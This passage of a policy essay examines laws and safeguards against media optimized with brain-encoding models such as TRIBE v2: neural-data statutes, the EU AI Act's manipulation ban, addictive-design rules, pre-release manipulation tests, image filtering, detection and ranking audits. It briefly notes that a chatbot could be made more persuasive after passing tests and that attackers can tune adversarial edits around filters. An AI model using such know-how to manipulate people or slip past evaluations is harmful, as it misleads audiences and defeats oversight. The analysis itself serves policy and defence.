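When a company uses TRIBE v2 to score a video, nobody measures the viewer's nervous system, so laws that define neural data by measurement don't protect the viewer. Those laws may protect the volunteers whose brain scans trained the model, but a company could still use the model to edit an advertisement for millions of other people.

Even Delaware's rule on inferences probably wouldn't apply, because a prediction for an average brain reveals nothing about a particular resident. If a company adjusted the model to one user's viewing history, someone could argue that its predictions reveal that user's neural data, but no court seems to have considered this. The gap is largely deliberate. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation told KFF Health News that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect neural data, not to regulate algorithms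 that might use it.

The main federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), or MIND Act, addresses such models more fully. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a year to study neural data and recommend rules. Its definition of neural data still depends on measurement, but its definition of neurotechnology includes systems that "predict" a person's nervous system, which might cover TRIBE. The FTC would also have to propose standards for "computational models of the brain" and study neuromarketing and designs that deliberately encourage addictive use.

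The bill would place no direct duties on companies. Its sponsors introduced it in September 2025, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. In the meantime, the FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive practices under its general powers. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that this means judging each case separately.

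Chile amended its constitution earlier, in 2021, to protect neural data, as *Neurorights versus externalism about mental content* recounts. Browning (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength*, lists Chile, Mexico and Brazil among the leaders in this field. The amendment requires lawmakers to protect brain activity itself as well as information from it. In principle, that could include activity that someone alters with an image but never records. The best-known case under the amendment, however, was about recordings. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's data.

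UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology that took effect on 12 November 2025, according to Smedley (2025). It is the international text that deals most directly with optimized media. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that the recommendation calls for governments to ban the use of neural data for manipulation in recommender systems, restrict its use for "nudging" and prohibit marketing through neurotechnology while people sleep. The recommendation also covers other data from which someone could infer mental states, according to a UNESCO brochure. But it is not binding, and a ban on using neural data manipulatively would not settle whether a brain response predicted from a video counts as neural data.

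In *Governing neuro-AI*, published in September 2026, the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism called on governments to look beyond data and govern the whole chain of devices, models, cloud services and business practices. It acknowledged that the capabilities it worries about are unevenly developed, and said rules should be proportionate to present abilities as well as plausible future ones.

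An early version of Vermont's bill H.814 would have banned electronic devices from bypassing a person's conscious decision-making without consent, but legislators removed the ban before passing the bill. The version that passed, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), recognizes a right to protection from "manipulation of an individual's brain activity" but has no penalties. It gives an advisory council until 15 January 2027 to recommend further protections.

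### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act regulates the influence itself, whether or not anyone measured a brain. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban applies only to systems that meet all of several conditions. The system must use a subliminal technique "beyond a person's consciousness", or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one. Its aim or effect must be to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. The person must then make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

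The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They aren't binding, but they show how regulators may read it. Subliminal techniques include images flashed too briefly to notice and pictures hidden inside other pictures. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The ban can also cover a system that has learned manipulative tactics nobody intended. Under the guidelines, personalized advertising is not manipulative in itself. In one of their examples, a music service infers listeners' emotions and chooses songs to suit them, which is allowed because it is unlikely to cause significant harm.

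The conditions apply differently to the online shop's invisible edit and to a feed tuned for engagement:

| Condition | Invisible edit to a product photograph | Feed tuned for engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, since viewers can't perceive the change | Unclear, since viewers see each video but not why the system chose it |
| Appreciably impaired decision | Doubtful if the effect is a few percentage points | Plausible for compulsive use, harder to show for ordinary viewing |
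| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | For a few buyers in a hundred, if the laboratory bias carried over to shopping | Probably, in the form of some extra viewing |
| Significant harm | Unlikely for most products | Possible for vulnerable users, for example through lost sleep |

The invisible edit is manipulation on most philosophical accounts, yet it would probably be legal under this article unless the shop sold something dangerous. The feed's harm is easier to imagine, but its technique is harder to classify. A regulator would also have to show that the system caused the harm, and a teenager who sleeps badly may be scrolling because they can't sleep.

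Older European laws may suit the shop's edit better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids practices that fall short of professional standards and materially distort an average consumer's decisions, and it doesn't require significant harm. European media law also bans subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising without a test of harm, but it wouldn't cover a still photograph in an online shop.

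Commentators disagree about how well these laws work together. Sitra, a Finnish public fund, argues in *Can the new AI Act eradicate technology-assisted manipulation of the human mind* that European legislation protects people from manipulation linked to neurotechnology. Colarocco (2026) argues in *Europe’s AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed* that cognitive manipulation falls into a gap between the rules on data, platforms and AI. Colarocco seems right about the AI Act in the case of small, hidden influences on ordinary purchases. Removing the Act's harm condition would close that gap, but it would also require regulators to decide which everyday advertising techniques impair an informed decision.

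The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems. It did not propose to rewrite the ban on manipulation.

### Rules on addictive design

Regulators have relied more on laws about platform design to address feeds, which means they don't have to prove that a particular video manipulated a particular person. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' well-being. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law through infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It suggested changes such as effective screen breaks and a different recommender system. TikTok rejected the findings.

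In the United States, similar changes have come from lawsuits. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by 52 attorneys general that its platforms harmed children. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Meta also accepted limits on teenagers' daily use, night-time access and notifications, and agreed to have an independent auditor check its compliance. A 2024 California law requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a child a feed ranked using the child's past behaviour. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has challenged that law in court as a restriction on speech.

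The evidence that such rules reduce use is stronger than the evidence that they make people feel better. A chronological feed cut the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, but none of the feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge detectably improved well-being. Those experiments tested adults, so the results may be of little use in predicting how a night-time limit would affect a 14-year-old.

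The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to let users turn personalization off. This option may come too late for users who, like those on X, still follow accounts that the algorithm led them to.

The main drawbacks are reduced privacy and access. A platform can't apply rules for teenagers without estimating or checking users' ages, including those of adults. McKinney's *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the Kids Online Safety Act and three related bills censorious and invasive. The Centre for Future Generations' *Cognitive integrity is the next frontier in AI governance* reports that groups working with LGBTQ+ youth warn that age restrictions cut off the people who most need contact online. It also reports that the Trump administration sanctioned European officials over content moderation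 and enforcement of the Digital Services Act. European regulators may therefore face diplomatic retaliation for acting against American platforms.

### Tests before release

Before releasing a model, some AI laboratories test whether it could manipulate people. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The framework sets a threshold for models that could be misused to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its own framework in April 2025, saying it would address the problem through other means, such as rules against using its models for political campaigning. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories should assess for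 their most advanced models.

A useful test has to measure the effect on people, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, because a model's rating of its own persuasiveness is weak evidence. Even a test on people can miss risks if it is done only before release. An outsider could make an open-source chatbot more persuasive by adding a reward model after the chatbot had passed, and a short test conversation can't show the effects of months of daily use.

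These policies concern chatbots and similar general-purpose models. An encoding model such as TRIBE v2 can't hold a conversation, so a persuasion test designed for chatbots would not detect any risk from it. A better test would measure whether editors who use its predictions change audiences' choices more than editors who don't.

### Conditions on encoding models

The developer of an encoding model could keep it private, vet its users or restrict how they use it. A ban on commercial use, like the one in TRIBE v2's licence, may deter a large advertiser that has lawyers, but it does little to stop someone who downloads the model and runs it in private.

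Researchers could also set limits earlier, when they recruit volunteers for brain scans. Someone who agreed to help neuroscience might not want their data to improve advertisements. The MIND Act calls for the FTC to consider a separate and conspicuous form of consent for using neural data to build brain models. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley et al., 2026) proposes basic safeguards on privacy, consent, bias and the sharing of benefits. *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (US National Institutes of Health BRAIN Initiative, 2026) records talks on privacy, consent and bias in such models. Separate consent would give volunteers a say in how others use their scans, but it would not protect audiences if enough volunteers agreed.

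Withholding models would make it harder for researchers to check claims about them. Sahu and Pandey, like Rodrigues, could test TRIBE's predictions only because they had access to the model. Their results are some of the best evidence against exaggerated marketing claims. As long as brain predictions add so little to simpler methods, restricting the models would probably do more to hinder this checking than to prevent manipulation. The case for restriction would be stronger if a model reliably helped change people's choices or was fitted to a particular person's brain.

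### Cleaning and checking images

A phone or browser could blur, compress or add noise to every picture before showing it, in the hope of destroying any hidden edit. For artificial networks, one version of this defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. In randomized smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get the same label, no edit shorter than

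$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here $p$ is more than half, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. With heavy noise of 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and 99 per cent agreement, $R$ is $0.25 \times 2.33$, or about 0.58.

This is a small distance compared with the edits in the earlier experiments. People did not notice edits with a pixel budget of 1 that affected a monkey's neurons, and the edits that made people report a different animal had a budget of 30. A guarantee against edits of that size would require noise of about 13, which would destroy the picture. The guarantee also applies to a program that takes a vote over many noisy copies. A person sees one picture, so the guarantee may not hold for a human brain.

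Ordinary blurring or compression might still weaken the smallest edits, and platforms already compress most uploads. But an attacker who knows about the filter can account for it when searching for effective edits, much as Elsayed's team accounted for the eye's blur. Stronger filtering would spoil fine detail for everyone, including doctors looking at scans, and would do little against the strong edits, which seem to add real shapes to a picture.

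Platforms could instead try to detect altered images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people upload 100 million pictures a day and 100 of them contain a perturbation designed to influence viewers. A detector that catches 99 of these and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others would raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. Routine edits such as sharpening and beauty filters would make detection even harder.

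A detector would also find nothing unusual in many brain-guided images, such as the pictures of faces that strongly activate the brain's face area. Flashing can be checked against measurable safety limits, but no known visual feature separates an image chosen for its effect on the brain from one an editor liked.

Signed records of a picture's origin and edits could help where a trustworthy original exists. If a manufacturer signed its product photograph, a browser could warn shoppers that a shop had changed it. This wouldn't catch a manufacturer that optimized the original, and the warnings would help little if every shop adjusted the colours.

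### Logs and audits

Auditors can examine how a company chooses what to show without having to detect anything in the pictures. The company would log what each user saw, which version it was, why the system selected it and what the system was optimizing for. Auditors could then check whether the company had used brain signals, and whether it had optimized for something more ordinary, such as time spent watching.

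Suppose that a video app adds a predicted brain response $\hat{b}$ to the ranking formula for user $u$ and video $v$:

$$\text{score}(u,v)=\sum_k w_k\,\hat{y}_k(u,v)+w_b\,\hat{b}(u,v)$$

An auditor could have the company set $w_b$ to zero for a random half of users, then compare how long the two groups watch, what they buy and whether they later regret it. Any difference between the groups would directly measure the brain term's effect, so the auditor wouldn't have to interpret any brain region. If the groups behave alike, the term probably adds little power. The same experiment works for the weights on watch time or likes.

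Without access to the ranking weights, Gauthier and colleagues had to pay thousands of people to test X's feed, and they still couldn't separate the pursuit of engagement from other goals in the ranking. An auditor who could see and change the weights might have been able to separate them.

The Digital Services Act provides some of the necessary powers. It requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, explain the main factors in their recommendations and give approved researchers access to some data. The auditor in the Meta settlement has the narrower job of checking that Meta keeps to the agreed terms. Neither arrangement guarantees an experiment on what a platform optimizes.

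Audits also have drawbacks. Detecting very small effects takes very large groups, so small platforms couldn't run a sensitive test. A company could also infer someone's moods and weaknesses from a complete record of what they watched and how they responded. Keeping records only briefly and allowing access only inside a secure system would reduce that danger, but would make it harder to study effects that build up over months.
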